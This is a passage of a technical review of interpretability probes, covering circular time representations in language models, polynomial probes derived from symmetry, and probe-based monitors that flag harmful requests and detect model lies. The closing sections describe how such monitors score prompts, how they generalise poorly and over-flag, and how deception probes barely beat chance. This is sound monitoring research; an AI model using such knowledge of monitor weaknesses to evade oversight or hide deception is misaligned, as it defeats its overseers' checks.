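Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that such circles can consist of ordinary linear features in superposition. They trained an autoencoder on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage, compressing each list into 1,000 numbers. The months again formed a circle. Overlap between features helped the autoencoder, because words that occur together support each other's reconstruction. For example, "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas". In the usual account of superposition, by contrast, overlap is noise that a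 network has to filter out.

A linear decoder could recover which months were present with an R² of 0.98, so Prieto and colleagues classify the months as linearly superposed. To score this high, the decoder must be using more than the circle's two dimensions. If exactly one month appeared at a time, all equally often, the best linear estimate from two circular coordinates would explain only 2/11, or 18%, of the variance in whether a given month was present. The exact figure would differ for real passages, where months overlap. The circle is a two-dimensional view of a larger arrangement. When the researchers gave the autoencoder more dimensions, the months moved towards perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared.

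Prieto and colleagues do not claim that all circles arise this way. They distinguish *presence-coding* features, which indicate whether something is there, from *value-coding* features, which hold a quantity such as an angle or a coordinate. They trained one network to add numbers modulo a fixed number and another to output the direction from one city to another. The training data had no correlations that could explain a circle or a map, yet the first network learned linear codes for sines and cosines, and the second learned linear codes for map coordinates.

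They also tested whether these networks use the value-coding directions. Keeping only those directions left the map network's accuracy at 93%, compared with 98% normally, and removing them reduced it to 22%. The addition network's accuracy was 94% with only those directions, 100% normally and 3% without them. There was no comparable test for the months in the autoencoder, because its only task was to reproduce its input. Correlations in the data explain why a circle appears, but a language model may still use it.

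### Adding months without turning the circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It does not rotate halfway around the circle of months, which would also give the right answer.

They located the calculation by training small subspaces that, when copied from one prompt to another, change the answer in a predictable way. At the final token, the month and the number of months to add were both readable just before the second half of layer 18, and the result appeared just after it. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February". Across months, days and hours, such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary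 sum, made the model output 14. For months, this worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. The model must still distinguish 14 from 2 at this point, although both stand for February.

Feucht and colleagues also repeated the circular probes. They found the circle at the word for the month throughout the network, but at the final token they could not reliably find one for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had done the addition. The model adds using circles with periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than a circle with period 12. For each period T, a pair of linear probes read the sine and cosine of 2πn/T, where n is the sum. The researchers could steer the answers about months, days and hours using probes trained only on ordinary addition, but they had to make the edits ten times their natural size.

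The addition itself takes a product. If x and y are the angles for the two numbers, then

cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y

If the hidden state stores only the sines and cosines of x and y, reading cos(x + y) requires a quadratic probe. Once the network has computed the sum and written it to the hidden state, a linear probe is enough. Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, each of which multiplies two scores computed from the hidden state. On the calendar tasks, about 17 of these neurons have one score that responds to the month, day or hour and another that responds to the number being added. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

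These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who edited the representation of the day word in early layers, before the model does any addition. The model can use that circle to represent the day named in the question and other circles to compute the sum. The two studies used different models, though, and Feucht and colleagues caution that their mechanism may not extend beyond Llama-3.1-8B.

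### The space between the days

If the circle of days represents time continuously, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should correspond to a time such as late Monday night. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral. Adding "very early" to a day moved its hidden state towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this test in Llama-3.1-8B with clock times. The shifts were real but small, at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. The researchers then used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the hidden state halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it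 the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore uses a representation of time of day other than the one on the circle.

Steering around the circle at layer 2 also changed the model's later hidden states and output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as seven separate states arranged in a circle. They caution that researchers do not yet fully understand what causes such stable regions, and that the words for the days themselves account for part of the effect.

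The distance from the centre seems to carry information that the angle does not. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the hidden state inwards along the spoke for one of the days, rather than along the arc between them. At an even split, its distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when the prompt was certain. As with "food" and "country" in BlueDot's network, the direction reflects one property and the size another. But Gupta and colleagues did not test whether changing the distance would change the model's expressed confidence, so the link between distance and uncertainty is so far only a correlation.

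## Polynomial probes derived from symmetry

Researchers chose the quadratic probes discussed so far to suit particular properties, such as the distance between two words. Lee and Kondor's *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* gives a general argument for polynomial probes. The coordinates of a hidden state are partly arbitrary, because we can change them without changing the model's output. Lee and Kondor therefore look for probe families that can read the same properties in any of these coordinates. They prove that, under some further conditions, the only such families are the polynomials up to a fixed degree.

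### Two models with the same output scores

A language model scores every possible next token by multiplying its final hidden state h by a matrix Λ, which has one row of weights per token. Suppose one token's score is 3h₁ + h₂. If we double the first coordinate of every hidden state and halve every weight that applies to it, the score becomes 1.5(2h₁) + h₂, which is the same number. In general, we can replace h with Gh and Λ with ΛG⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, without changing any score.

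Lee and Kondor prove that this is the only way for two models to have the same scores, provided that both have final hidden states of d dimensions, that the hidden states span all d dimensions, and that both output matrices have rank d (so every direction affects some score). The proof is short:

1. Choose d tokens whose rows in Λ are linearly independent, and stack those rows into a square matrix L. Stack the second model's rows for the same tokens into a matrix V.
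2. Because the scores are equal, Vh* = Lh for every input, where h* is the second model's hidden state.
3. V must be invertible. If some combination of its rows were zero, the same combination of the first model's scores would be zero on every input. That is impossible, because the rows of L are independent and the first model's hidden states span the whole space.
4. Therefore h* = V⁻¹Lh, with the same matrix G = V⁻¹L for every input.

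A model's output is usually a set of probabilities, which stay the same if we add the same number to every score. The proof then uses differences between scores, and it works as long as the differences between the tokens' rows also span all d dimensions. If the output layer adds a bias to each score, the two models' hidden states may also differ by a shift that the biases cancel, so they are related by an affine map, h* = Gh + b.

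*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) had already proved the linear part of this result, that equal output probabilities imply linearly related representations if the inputs and outputs are diverse enough. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) unifies that proof and similar ones.

Real models never match exactly, so Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version. If two models' lists of scores typically differ by ε, some linear map converts one model's hidden states into the other's with a typical error of at most ε/σ. σ is the smallest singular value of the second model's output matrix, which measures how strongly the scores respond to the hidden-state direction that affects them least. If σ is 0.01, a difference of 0.1 in the scores means the bound allows an error of 10 in the hidden states. Similar predictions also do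 not guarantee similar scores. One model might give a token a probability of one in a million and another one in a trillion. This hardly affects their predictions, but the token's score relative to a likely token's differs by about 14 between the two models.

### Why only polynomials remain

If a probe f reads some property from the first model's hidden states, the function f(G⁻¹(h* − b)) gives exactly the same readings on the second model. Lee and Kondor require this function to belong to the same probe family as f for every invertible G and every shift b. In other words, the family must be closed under affine maps. Linear probes meet this requirement because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Probes that read a single neuron fail it because G can spread that neuron's value over many coordinates.

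Lee and Kondor also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions. Any weighted sum of two probes in the family must also be in the family, and a fixed, finite number of coefficients must be enough to specify each probe. Apart from the trivial family that contains only the zero function, the families that meet all these requirements are the constants, all linear probes, all quadratic probes, all cubic probes and so on. The proof uses shifts, stretches and mixtures of coordinates in turn:

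1. If f is in the family, so is (f(h + te) − f(h))/t for any direction e and any step t other than zero. As t shrinks, this approaches the derivative of f. A finite-dimensional space contains its limits, so it contains the derivative too. (Lee and Kondor prove separately that every function in the family is smooth.)
2. A function and its repeated derivatives cannot all be independent in a finite-dimensional space, so f satisfies a linear differential equation with constant coefficients in each direction. The solutions are sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials, sines and cosines.
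3. Stretching rules out everything but polynomials. If sin x were in the family, sin 2x, sin 3x and all the others would be too, and together they would need infinitely many dimensions.
4. The parts of a polynomial with different degrees are each in the family. Stretching by t multiplies the degree-k part by tᵏ, so with enough values of t we can solve for each part.
5. Mixing coordinates gives every product of the highest degree. From h₁², replacing h₁ with h₁ + sh₂ gives h₁² + 2sh₁h₂ + s²h₂², and combining several values of s isolates h₁h₂ and h₂².
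6. The derivatives of these products supply all the terms of lower degree.

*On Loewner's characterization of polynomials* (Almira, 2016) gives a new proof of a 1959 theorem that, in two or more dimensions, every finite-dimensional space of continuous functions closed under shifts, rotations and reflections consists of polynomials. The theorem fails in one dimension, where the linear combinations of 2ˣ and 2⁻ˣ form a space that is closed under shifts and reflection. *Characterization of polynomials by their invariance properties* (Almira and Hu, 2025) extends the theorem to many other groups of coordinate changes.

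A family closed under a smaller group of transformations, however, need not contain *all* polynomials of a given degree. For example, the scores a‖h‖² + w·h + c, where ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, have only d + 2 coefficients, and their boundaries are spheres or flat surfaces. Shifts and rotations preserve both shapes, so this family is closed under them. It is not closed under all affine maps, because stretching one coordinate turns a sphere into an ellipsoid.

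The choice of probe also depends on whether representations can differ by a shift. Many language models, including the Llama family, have no biases in the output layer, so if two such models have equal outputs, their representations at that layer can differ only by a linear map. Any such map turns a score of the form hᵀAh, with no linear term or constant, into another score of the same form.

The theorem does not determine which degree to use. Lee and Kondor limit a probe's power by assuming at the start that the space of probe functions has finite dimension. Symmetry alone would not limit it, since the set of all continuous functions is also closed under affine maps.

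### CP rank and sparse products

A full quadratic probe has millions of coefficients at the width of a typical language model, so in practice researchers need a smaller family of probes. They can keep only a few products of coordinates, such as h₃h₇, but which products a probe needs depends on the choice of coordinates. The single term h₁² becomes three terms when h₁ + h₂ replaces h₁, and in 64 dimensions a change of coordinates can turn it into 2,080 terms, which a probe limited to 50 products cannot reproduce.

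Lee and Kondor prefer to limit the number of products of *linear scores*. The highest-degree part of a probe of degree m is then

α₁(v₁₁·h)(v₁₂·h)…(v₁ₘ·h) + … + α_R(v_R₁·h)(v_R₂·h)…(v_Rₘ·h)

and R, the number of products, is its CP rank. (CP stands for canonical polyadic, the name of a method for splitting up tensors.) A quadratic probe of rank one has the form

α(u·h + p)(v·h + q) + w·h + c

At d = 4,096 the probe has 12,292 coefficients. Substituting Gh + b for h turns each linear score into another linear score, since u·(Gh + b) = (Gᵀu)·h + u·b, so the number of products stays the same in any coordinates. The formula for a disc's colour in Othello-GPT has rank one because it is the product of a linear score for turn and a linear score for ownership. The squared food score that reveals "country" in BlueDot's network also has rank one, with u = v.

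Lee and Kondor compared a full quadratic probe with a sparse one that used 50 products, fitting both to an artificial quadratic target in 64 dimensions. They then changed the coordinates with random affine maps. For the full probe, they calculated the new coefficients by algebra, and its predictions changed by at most about 10⁻¹¹. The sparse probe, restricted to its original 50 products, had an average R² of −18.3, far worse than always predicting the mean. They did not refit the sparse probe, so this result measures whether it can be carried over to new coordinates, not how well a new sparse probe would do there.

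In another experiment, they did retrain the probes after each of 20 changes of coordinates. The probes read combinations of grammatical features from a 29-dimensional summary of Pythia-70m's hidden states.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation across coordinate systems |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.969 | 0.0008 |
| Quadratic, CP rank one | 0.985 | 0.0011 |
| Full quadratic | 0.985 | 0.0040 |
| MLP with a similar number of weights | 0.848 | 0.1883 |

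The rank-one probe was as accurate as the full quadratic probe and varied less. The MLP's result varied enormously.

Low-rank probes are harder to train because fitting a product of two linear scores is not a convex problem. Lee and Kondor trained each rank-one classifier from 30 to 50 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. The difficulty also showed up in a regression experiment, where the target was the area of a rectangle and the 64-dimensional input contained its width and height, mixed together with some noise. Although area is a single product, the rank-one probe reached an R² of 0.984, compared with 1.000 for the full quadratic probe. Even at rank 16, with slightly more coefficients than the full quadratic probe, it reached only 0.992.

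A linear probe explained 85% of the variance in area, which is less impressive than it sounds. Let x and y be the width and height, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then

xy = (x − ½)(y − ½) + x/2 + y/2 − ¼

The linear part accounts for six sevenths (86%) of the variance, and the true product for one seventh. A linear probe can therefore score well on a property defined as a product. In the XOR problem, each factor averages zero, so the product has no linear part.

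### Directions that a set of probes cannot read

The affine map between two models relates their entire hidden states, so the models must have the same width. Lee and Kondor show that linear probes can be transferred under a weaker condition. The weight vectors of k linear probes form the rows of a matrix W. If Wv = 0, adding v to a hidden state changes none of the k scores, so v is invisible to these probes. For example, with three coordinates and the probes h₁ + h₂ and h₃, the direction (1, −1, 0) is invisible, so the probes give the same scores for (2, 0, 5) and (0, 2, 5).

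If we treat hidden states that differ only by an invisible direction as one point, we get a space that Lee and Kondor call the probe-visible quotient. It has at most k dimensions, however wide the model is. They prove that if the linear probes on two models can express the same set of properties, the two quotients are the same up to an invertible linear map.

They tested this with 11 linear probes trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, including one for positive or negative sentiment. They ran the same unlabelled texts through Qwen and Mistral-7B, and used regression to predict Qwen's visible coordinates from Mistral's hidden states. The sentiment probe, transferred to Mistral without any Mistral labels, had an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.975 on Qwen. When the target was a copy of Qwen with random weights, the AUROC was 0.511.

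When Lee and Kondor left sentiment out of the set of probes that defined the visible coordinates, the transferred sentiment probe's AUROC fell to 0.490, while a map between the full hidden states still gave 0.972. They see the drop as an advantage because it shows the user that the remaining probes do not cover sentiment. But the drop occurs because the visible coordinates leave out information the probe needed. A user could instead keep the full map and compute how much of a probe's direction the other probes cover.

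### Alternating labels around a circle

In the XOR experiment, a linear probe scored 0.501 and a quadratic probe scored 1.000, which fits the theory. An affine map never raises the degree of a polynomial, so a property that needs degree two in one coordinate system needs it in every affinely equivalent one, and a linear probe would fail however much data it was trained on.

To test higher degrees, Lee and Kondor placed 2N evenly spaced points on a circle and gave them alternating labels. With N = 2, this is the four-point XOR problem again. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 were at chance, while probes of degree N were 98.5% to 99.5% accurate on held-out points.

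The degree must be at least N because the boundary of a polynomial probe of degree n can cross a circle at most 2n times, and alternating labels require 2N crossings. Degree N is enough because cos(Nθ), where θ is the angle around the circle, is a polynomial of degree N in the two coordinates. For N = 2, it is x² − y². Over these points, the labels have zero correlation with every polynomial of degree below N, so lower-degree probes minimize cross-entropy by ignoring the input and do no better than chance.

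The circle of weekdays is a more familiar example. A probe that separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days must have at least degree three. The label changes six times around the week, since Saturday and Sunday share a label, and a quadratic boundary can cross the circle at most four times. Multiplying the scores of three linear probes, one each for Monday, Wednesday and Friday, gives a cubic probe of CP rank one that separates the days correctly. Each linear probe is positive on its own day and negative on the other six. On each of those three days, one score is positive and two are negative, so the product is positive. On the other four days, all three scores are negative, so the product is negative.

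The argument assumes that the hidden state represents the day only as a position on the circle. If the seven days also differ in enough other directions, a linear probe can split them into any two groups. The probe degree needed to read a property therefore depends on how the network represents it, as it did for the colours in Othello-GPT.

Lee and Kondor make a stronger claim, that the minimum degree depends on the task and not on the network or the layer. To support it, they gave Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m sentences such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." and trained linear probes that classified the three truth values perfectly. They then fitted polynomials to the probes' three scores. At every layer tested, "A and B" needed degree one, "A XOR B" degree two, and the XOR of all three degree three.

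This result was nearly inevitable, because the polynomials had access only to the three scores, which contained the same three truth values at every layer. If a layer had also stored "A XOR B" along a separate direction, these polynomials could not have detected it. A linear probe on the whole hidden state could have, as Marks's probes detected XORs of unrelated features in LLaMA-2-13B. The experiment confirms the degree of each logical function given its inputs, but it does not test whether that degree is the same for every layer of a network.

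### The cost of a full quadratic probe

Lee and Kondor also tried full quadratic probes on real hidden states to predict whether a word is singular or plural. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Model | Dimensions | Linear | Quadratic, 64 principal components | Full quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 0.919 | 0.900 | 0.917 |
| Pythia-160m | 768 | 0.926 | 0.912 | not feasible |
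| Pythia-410m | 1,024 | 0.929 | 0.855 | not feasible |

On the smallest model, the full quadratic probe took 44 minutes to train, compared with 38 seconds for the linear probe, and was no more accurate. On the other two models, it exceeded the computing budget. The training method may be part of the problem, because treating every product of two coordinates as a separate input takes a lot of memory, and a program can compute hᵀAh without listing the products.

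Keeping only the 64 directions along which hidden states vary most made the quadratic probe practical, but it was less accurate than the linear probe, by more than 7 points on Pythia-410m. Some of the information about whether a word is singular or plural evidently lies outside those directions.

### Subject–verb agreement as a product

Subject-verb agreement is a natural test for quadratic probes. If we code each word as +1 for singular and −1 for plural, the subject and verb agree when the product of their codes is +1, which is the four-point problem again.

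Lee and Kondor scored each word with 30 linear probes for grammatical features such as part of speech, number and tense. They combined the scores for a subject and a verb into a list of 60 numbers and trained three kinds of probe on it to predict agreement. A polynomial in linear scores is also a polynomial in the hidden states, so the theory applies to these probes too. The table gives AUROC on held-out pairs, with a bilinear probe on the original hidden states for comparison.

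| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Quadratic, CP rank one | Bilinear, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 0.703 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 0.694 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 0.723 |

The rank-one probe beat the linear probe by 16.8 to 20.0 points. It also beat the full quadratic probe, even though that family includes every rank-one probe, because the full probe overfitted. With 1,830 terms and 4,000 training pairs, the full probe's AUROC was at least 0.995 in training but 0.82 to 0.87 in testing. The rank-one probe's AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 between training and testing. A rank-one probe computes exactly one product, so it is a good choice when a researcher knows that a property is one product of two readable features.

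The linear probe did better than chance, although a linear score cannot represent agreement. This could be because singulars and plurals were not equally common. If three quarters of the subjects and verbs are singular, nine tenths of the agreeing pairs are singular–singular, and adding the subject's and verb's singular scores gives an AUROC of 0.9. As with area, a linear probe can do fairly well on a product without representing it.

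The experiment does not show that Pythia computes agreement. The label is a product by definition, and the linear probes had already extracted both factors. Lee and Kondor also took each subject and verb from different sentences, so that the probe could not use clues about which sentence the words came from. The model therefore never processed the two words together, so its hidden states could not contain the result of comparing them, and the probe did all the multiplication. In a related test on Pythia-410m, a fixed rule based on the linear probes' scores achieved most of what a quadratic probe on those scores did, with a balanced accuracy of 0.805 compared with 0.863.

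Quadratic probes gained much less on properties of single words. Lee and Kondor tested three combinations of features, such as being a singular noun and the subject of a sentence. Linear probes on the 30 scores already had AUROCs between 0.956 and 0.993. Degree two added between 0.2 and 2.0 points, and degree three added at most another 0.1. A linear probe with a suitable threshold can handle features joined by "and", as these are.

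### Limits of the symmetry argument

The argument is exact only at the final layer, where a probe is least necessary. If the output matrix has rank d, the scores determine the final hidden state, so anything a probe finds there could also be computed from the scores. Researchers more often probe middle layers, as Lee and Kondor did with Pythia.

Symmetries in the middle layers can be much weaker. Many transformers divide the hidden state by a measure of its length before passing it to each layer. In such a model, we can rotate all the hidden states and adjust the weights to compensate, but shifting them or stretching them in one direction generally changes the output. Symmetry under rotation alone does not restrict probes to polynomials. For example, every rotation leaves the function exp(−‖h‖²) unchanged, so its multiples form a family that is closed under rotation and has one coefficient.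 Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries, which could allow other probe families.

The two models must also have the same width. Under the theorem's conditions, the table of all scores on all inputs has rank d, the model's width. Two models of different widths that satisfy the conditions therefore cannot have identical scores, so the theorem does not apply to a 512-dimensional model and its 768-dimensional successor. The result about visible directions covers such pairs, but it assumes that their probes express the same properties instead of deriving this from equal outputs.

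A more serious difficulty is that the theorem gives no reason to prefer low-rank polynomials to MLPs. If we substitute Gh + b for h in an MLP probe with biases and one hidden layer of 64 units, each unit still applies ReLU to a weighted sum plus a constant, so the result is another MLP with 64 units. MLPs of a fixed width are therefore closed under affine maps. The theorem excludes them only because they are not a linear space, since the sum of two such MLPs may need 128 units. But this condition also excludes the low-rank probes that Lee and Kondor recommend. The sum of two probes of CP rank one, for example, usually has rank two.

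Sums of rank-one quadratic probes are always quadratic, so they stay within a finite-dimensional space, while sums of MLPs have no such limit. This gives a reason to expect low-rank polynomials to be less able than MLPs to fit a feature that the model does not represent. The argument concerns the power of the probe, like those that began with part-of-speech tagging, and does not follow from symmetry.

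Training can also break the symmetry even when the probe family respects it. Researchers usually penalize the squared size of the weights, as Lee and Kondor did for their linear probes. If we stretch one coordinate by a factor of 10 without changing the model's outputs, a probe needs only a tenth of the weight on that coordinate for the same effect, and the penalty for that weight falls to a hundredth. The trained probe will then rely more on that coordinate, so two models with identical outputs can yield different probes.

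One remedy is to whiten the hidden states before training, rescaling them so they vary equally in all directions. After whitening, two affinely related sets of hidden states differ only by a rotation, which doesn't change the usual penalty. But whitening also removes the penalty's bias toward directions with large variation. That bias may help keep probes from relying on the accidental XORs that worried Marks. A feature can stand out from the noise in whitened data, but its original size no longer matters. If size affects how a middle layer uses a feature, a probe that ignores it may be less faithful to the model.

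## Detecting harmful requests with polynomials up to degree five

A monitor is a probe that runs while people use a model and flags inputs such as requests for help with a cyberattack. It has to predict correctly on inputs it was not trained on, but whether it is faithful to the model matters less. A monitor that predicts correctly is still useful even when it computes "harmful" from other features instead of reading it from the hidden state, and the model uses none of those features.

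The same probe can therefore be good enough for a monitor but useless for explaining the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), which traces a model's behaviour to specific features, left out a logistic-regression probe for truth because the features it relied on changed with the penalty on large weights, and so were not well defined. The probe's training accuracy was at least 0.98 under every penalty, and someone building a monitor could use whichever version was most accurate on new inputs.

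Monitors also raise practical questions that matter less in interpretability. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) says probes are appealing because they add little computation, since the model computes the hidden states anyway. It tested whether a probe still works when the deployed model runs with a different batch size or numerical precision, and found that it does for a fixed prompt.

For detecting harmful requests, a polynomial probe only has to improve predictions on new inputs by enough to justify the extra computation. Its extra power is not in itself a reason for suspicion.

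### Truncated polynomial classifiers

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, designed a polynomial monitor that can stop partway through its calculation. They average the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt into one vector z and compute the score

s = b + w·z + Q₂(z) + Q₃(z) + Q₄(z) + Q₅(z)

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each Qₖ adds the terms of degree k:

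Qₖ(z) = λ₁(u₁·z)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂·z)ᵏ + … + λ_R(u_R·z)ᵏ

Every degree has its own vectors u and coefficients λ. The number of terms, R, is the CP rank, which was 64 in the main experiments.

This form is symmetric, because each term is a power of one linear score and not a product of several different ones. It can still represent such products. For example,

(p·z)(q·z) = ¼((p + q)·z)² − ¼((p − q)·z)²

so the product of turn and ownership that gives a disc's colour in Othello-GPT would take two squares. Symmetry reduces the number of weights considerably. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 5,376-dimensional hidden states, the polynomial has 1,381,889 weights. With a separate vector for every factor it would have about 4.8 million, and a full polynomial of degree five would have about 38 quadrillion coefficients.

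Oldfield and colleagues train one degree at a time:

1. They fit a linear probe and freeze its weights.
2. They add Q₂ and train only its weights, so that b + w·z + Q₂(z) predicts the labels as well as possible. They then freeze those weights too.
3. They do the same for Q₃, Q₄ and Q₅.

Each stage learns to correct the errors left by earlier stages. The resulting polynomial contains five classifiers, and the first is the original linear probe. When the researchers trained all the degrees together instead, the full polynomial worked, but its shorter versions were unreliable.

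### One request through the cascade

A user can fix the degree for all prompts or let the number of computed terms vary by prompt. In the second mode, called a cascade, the probe converts its running score s into a probability of harm, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). It stops as soon as this probability is at most τ or at least 1 − τ, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 0.5.

Take τ = 0.1 and an ambiguous request with the two-dimensional average z = (1, 2). The weights in this example are invented, with one term per degree:

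| Degree | Term added | Running score | Probability of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 + 0.5·1 + 0.2·2 = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.1·(1 + 2)² = 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.79 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.15·(0 + 2)³ = 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.92 | Stop: harmful |

The probe never computes degrees four and five. A request with a linear score of −4 would have a probability of 0.02 and would stop after the first step. The cascade therefore saves the most computation on easy prompts, but it cannot correct the linear probe's confident errors.

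On Gemma 3, the cascade often matched the full polynomial. Oldfield and colleagues describe it as using only slightly more weights, on average, than the linear probe. "Slightly" is relative to the full polynomial, which has 257 times as many weights as the linear probe. Each degree above the first adds 64 times the linear probe's weights, so sending 1% of prompts on to degree two raises the average number of weights used per prompt by 64%.

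The computation saved is small compared with what the language model uses. The whole polynomial has about 0.005% as many weights as Gemma 3, and it runs once per prompt, while the model processes every token. A cascade saves much more computation when its last stage is another language model.

### Results on four models

The main experiments used WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled harmful or harmless, many of them deliberately hard to classify. It has about 87,000 training examples and 1,700 test examples. Oldfield and colleagues held back a fifth of the training examples for validation. They tried two layers of each model and reported results from the one with the better validation score.

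They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags). The bilinear probe is a low-rank quadratic form without a separate linear term. The MLP and the early-exit MLP each have about as many weights as the polynomial. The early-exit MLP is deeper and can give an answer after each layer. The table gives F1 on the test set in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

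| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Early-exit MLP | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.39 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.24 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 87.31 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 83.84 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe and both kinds of MLP on every model, but its average gain over the linear probe was only 0.9 points. On Qwen3 the gain was 0.04 points, which is about one test prompt at most. The bilinear probe beat the polynomial on Llama 3.2 and came within 0.07 points of it on Gemma 3, so most of the gain on those two models does not require terms above degree two.

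Switching from validation to test prompts affected scores far more than the choice of probe did. Every probe in the table lost between 9 and 13 points, and the polynomial's advantage also shrank. On Qwen3, it led the linear probe by 1.85 points in validation but by almost nothing on the test prompts.

The choice of layer mattered about as much as the degree. The Llama 3.2 results in the table come from layer 16. In a wider search of the same model, a linear probe at layer 12 scored 84.62, higher than the polynomial's 84.48 at layer 16. Layer 12 also gave the linear probe its best validation score, so a researcher could have chosen it without looking at the test set. At that layer the polynomial scored 84.78, only 0.16 points more than the linear probe.

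Rank-one polynomials did not reliably improve on the linear probe, and Oldfield and colleagues recommend a rank of at least about 32. F1 levelled off when they continued training up to degree ten. Adding a degree sometimes worsened test results, as did adding layers to the MLPs.

The gains were also larger than average on some kinds of harm. At layer 40 of Gemma 3, the polynomial was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe both on requests for private information about individuals and on prompts involving stereotypes and discrimination. It beat the early-exit MLP by up to 6 points in some categories. But these are the largest differences among many categories, each with only a fraction of the 1,700 test prompts, so chance may account for part of them. Layer 40 was also a poor layer for the linear probe, whose overall F1 was 86.86 there, compared with 88.03 at layer 32.

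### The same probes on other datasets

The best evidence for the higher degrees comes from datasets the probes weren't trained on. Oldfield and colleagues tested the Gemma 3 probes at layer 40 on 5,083 user prompts from ToxicChat, 1,680 texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset, and 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench.

| Test set | Probe | Harmful prompts flagged (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) | F1 (%) |
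|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Linear | 78.7 | 12.5 | 46.3 |
| ToxicChat | Polynomial | 82.2 | 8.0 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI moderation | Linear | 85.4 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
| OpenAI moderation | Polynomial | 90.0 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
| HarmBench | Linear | 99.0 | – | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | Polynomial | 100.0 | – | 100.0 |

On the first two datasets, the polynomial flagged more of the harmful prompts and fewer of the harmless ones than the linear probe did. Changing the linear probe's threshold could not have produced both improvements, because lowering it flags more prompts of both kinds. The polynomial therefore separated harmful from harmless prompts better on these datasets, though this result comes from one layer of one model.

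Both probes still flagged too many harmless prompts. On ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are toxic, only 44% of the prompts that the polynomial flagged were toxic. Oldfield and colleagues attribute this mainly to different standards of harm. For example, their probes flagged a request for a love story in which the girl dies, which is labeled harmless in ToxicChat. They conclude that a probe partly learns its training dataset's standard for what a model should allow.

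### Tracing a score to pairs of neurons

Oldfield and colleagues also present the polynomial as easier to interpret than an MLP. At degree two, the contribution of any two coordinates i and j to the score is exactly

2(λ₁u₁ᵢu₁ⱼ + … + λ_R u_Rᵢu_Rⱼ)zᵢzⱼ

The polynomial cut off at degree two gave a score of 18.11 to a request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb. The two pairs of coordinates that raised the score most, 4,830 with 2,483 and 4,830 with 4,916, each added 0.005.

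A person can learn little from these numbers, because there are over 14 million pairs, the largest contributions are tiny, and nobody knows what the individual coordinates mean. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations are dense and "lack obvious legibility to humans". They suggest using sparse features instead of coordinates, or limiting the probe to a few interactions.

The formula also describes the probe rather than the language model. It shows exactly why the monitor raised an alarm, which could help someone debug the monitor, but the language model may never combine those coordinates itself.

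### Small training sets and requests on the same topic

*Beyond Linear Probes* (ICLR 2026) reports no tests of polynomials on small training sets. According to the paper, both polynomials and MLPs would probably need stronger regularization there to avoid overfitting.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a quadratic version on a harder problem with less data. They trained probes on 1,000 examples to detect lies by language models, then tested them on four other kinds of deception. On Mistral Small 3.1, the quadratic probe had an average AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression. On Gemma 2 27B, the quadratic probe did better, with 0.54 compared with 0.49. Chance is 0.5, so neither probe was a usable lie detector.

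The hidden states did contain a usable signal. Moustafa and colleagues asked each model in a follow-up question whether it had been deceptive, and trained a new linear probe on half of each test set. On the other half, these probes had average AUROCs of 0.93 on Mistral and 0.77 on Gemma. Training on the kind of lie being tested helped much more than adding quadratic terms, although the follow-up question may also have helped.

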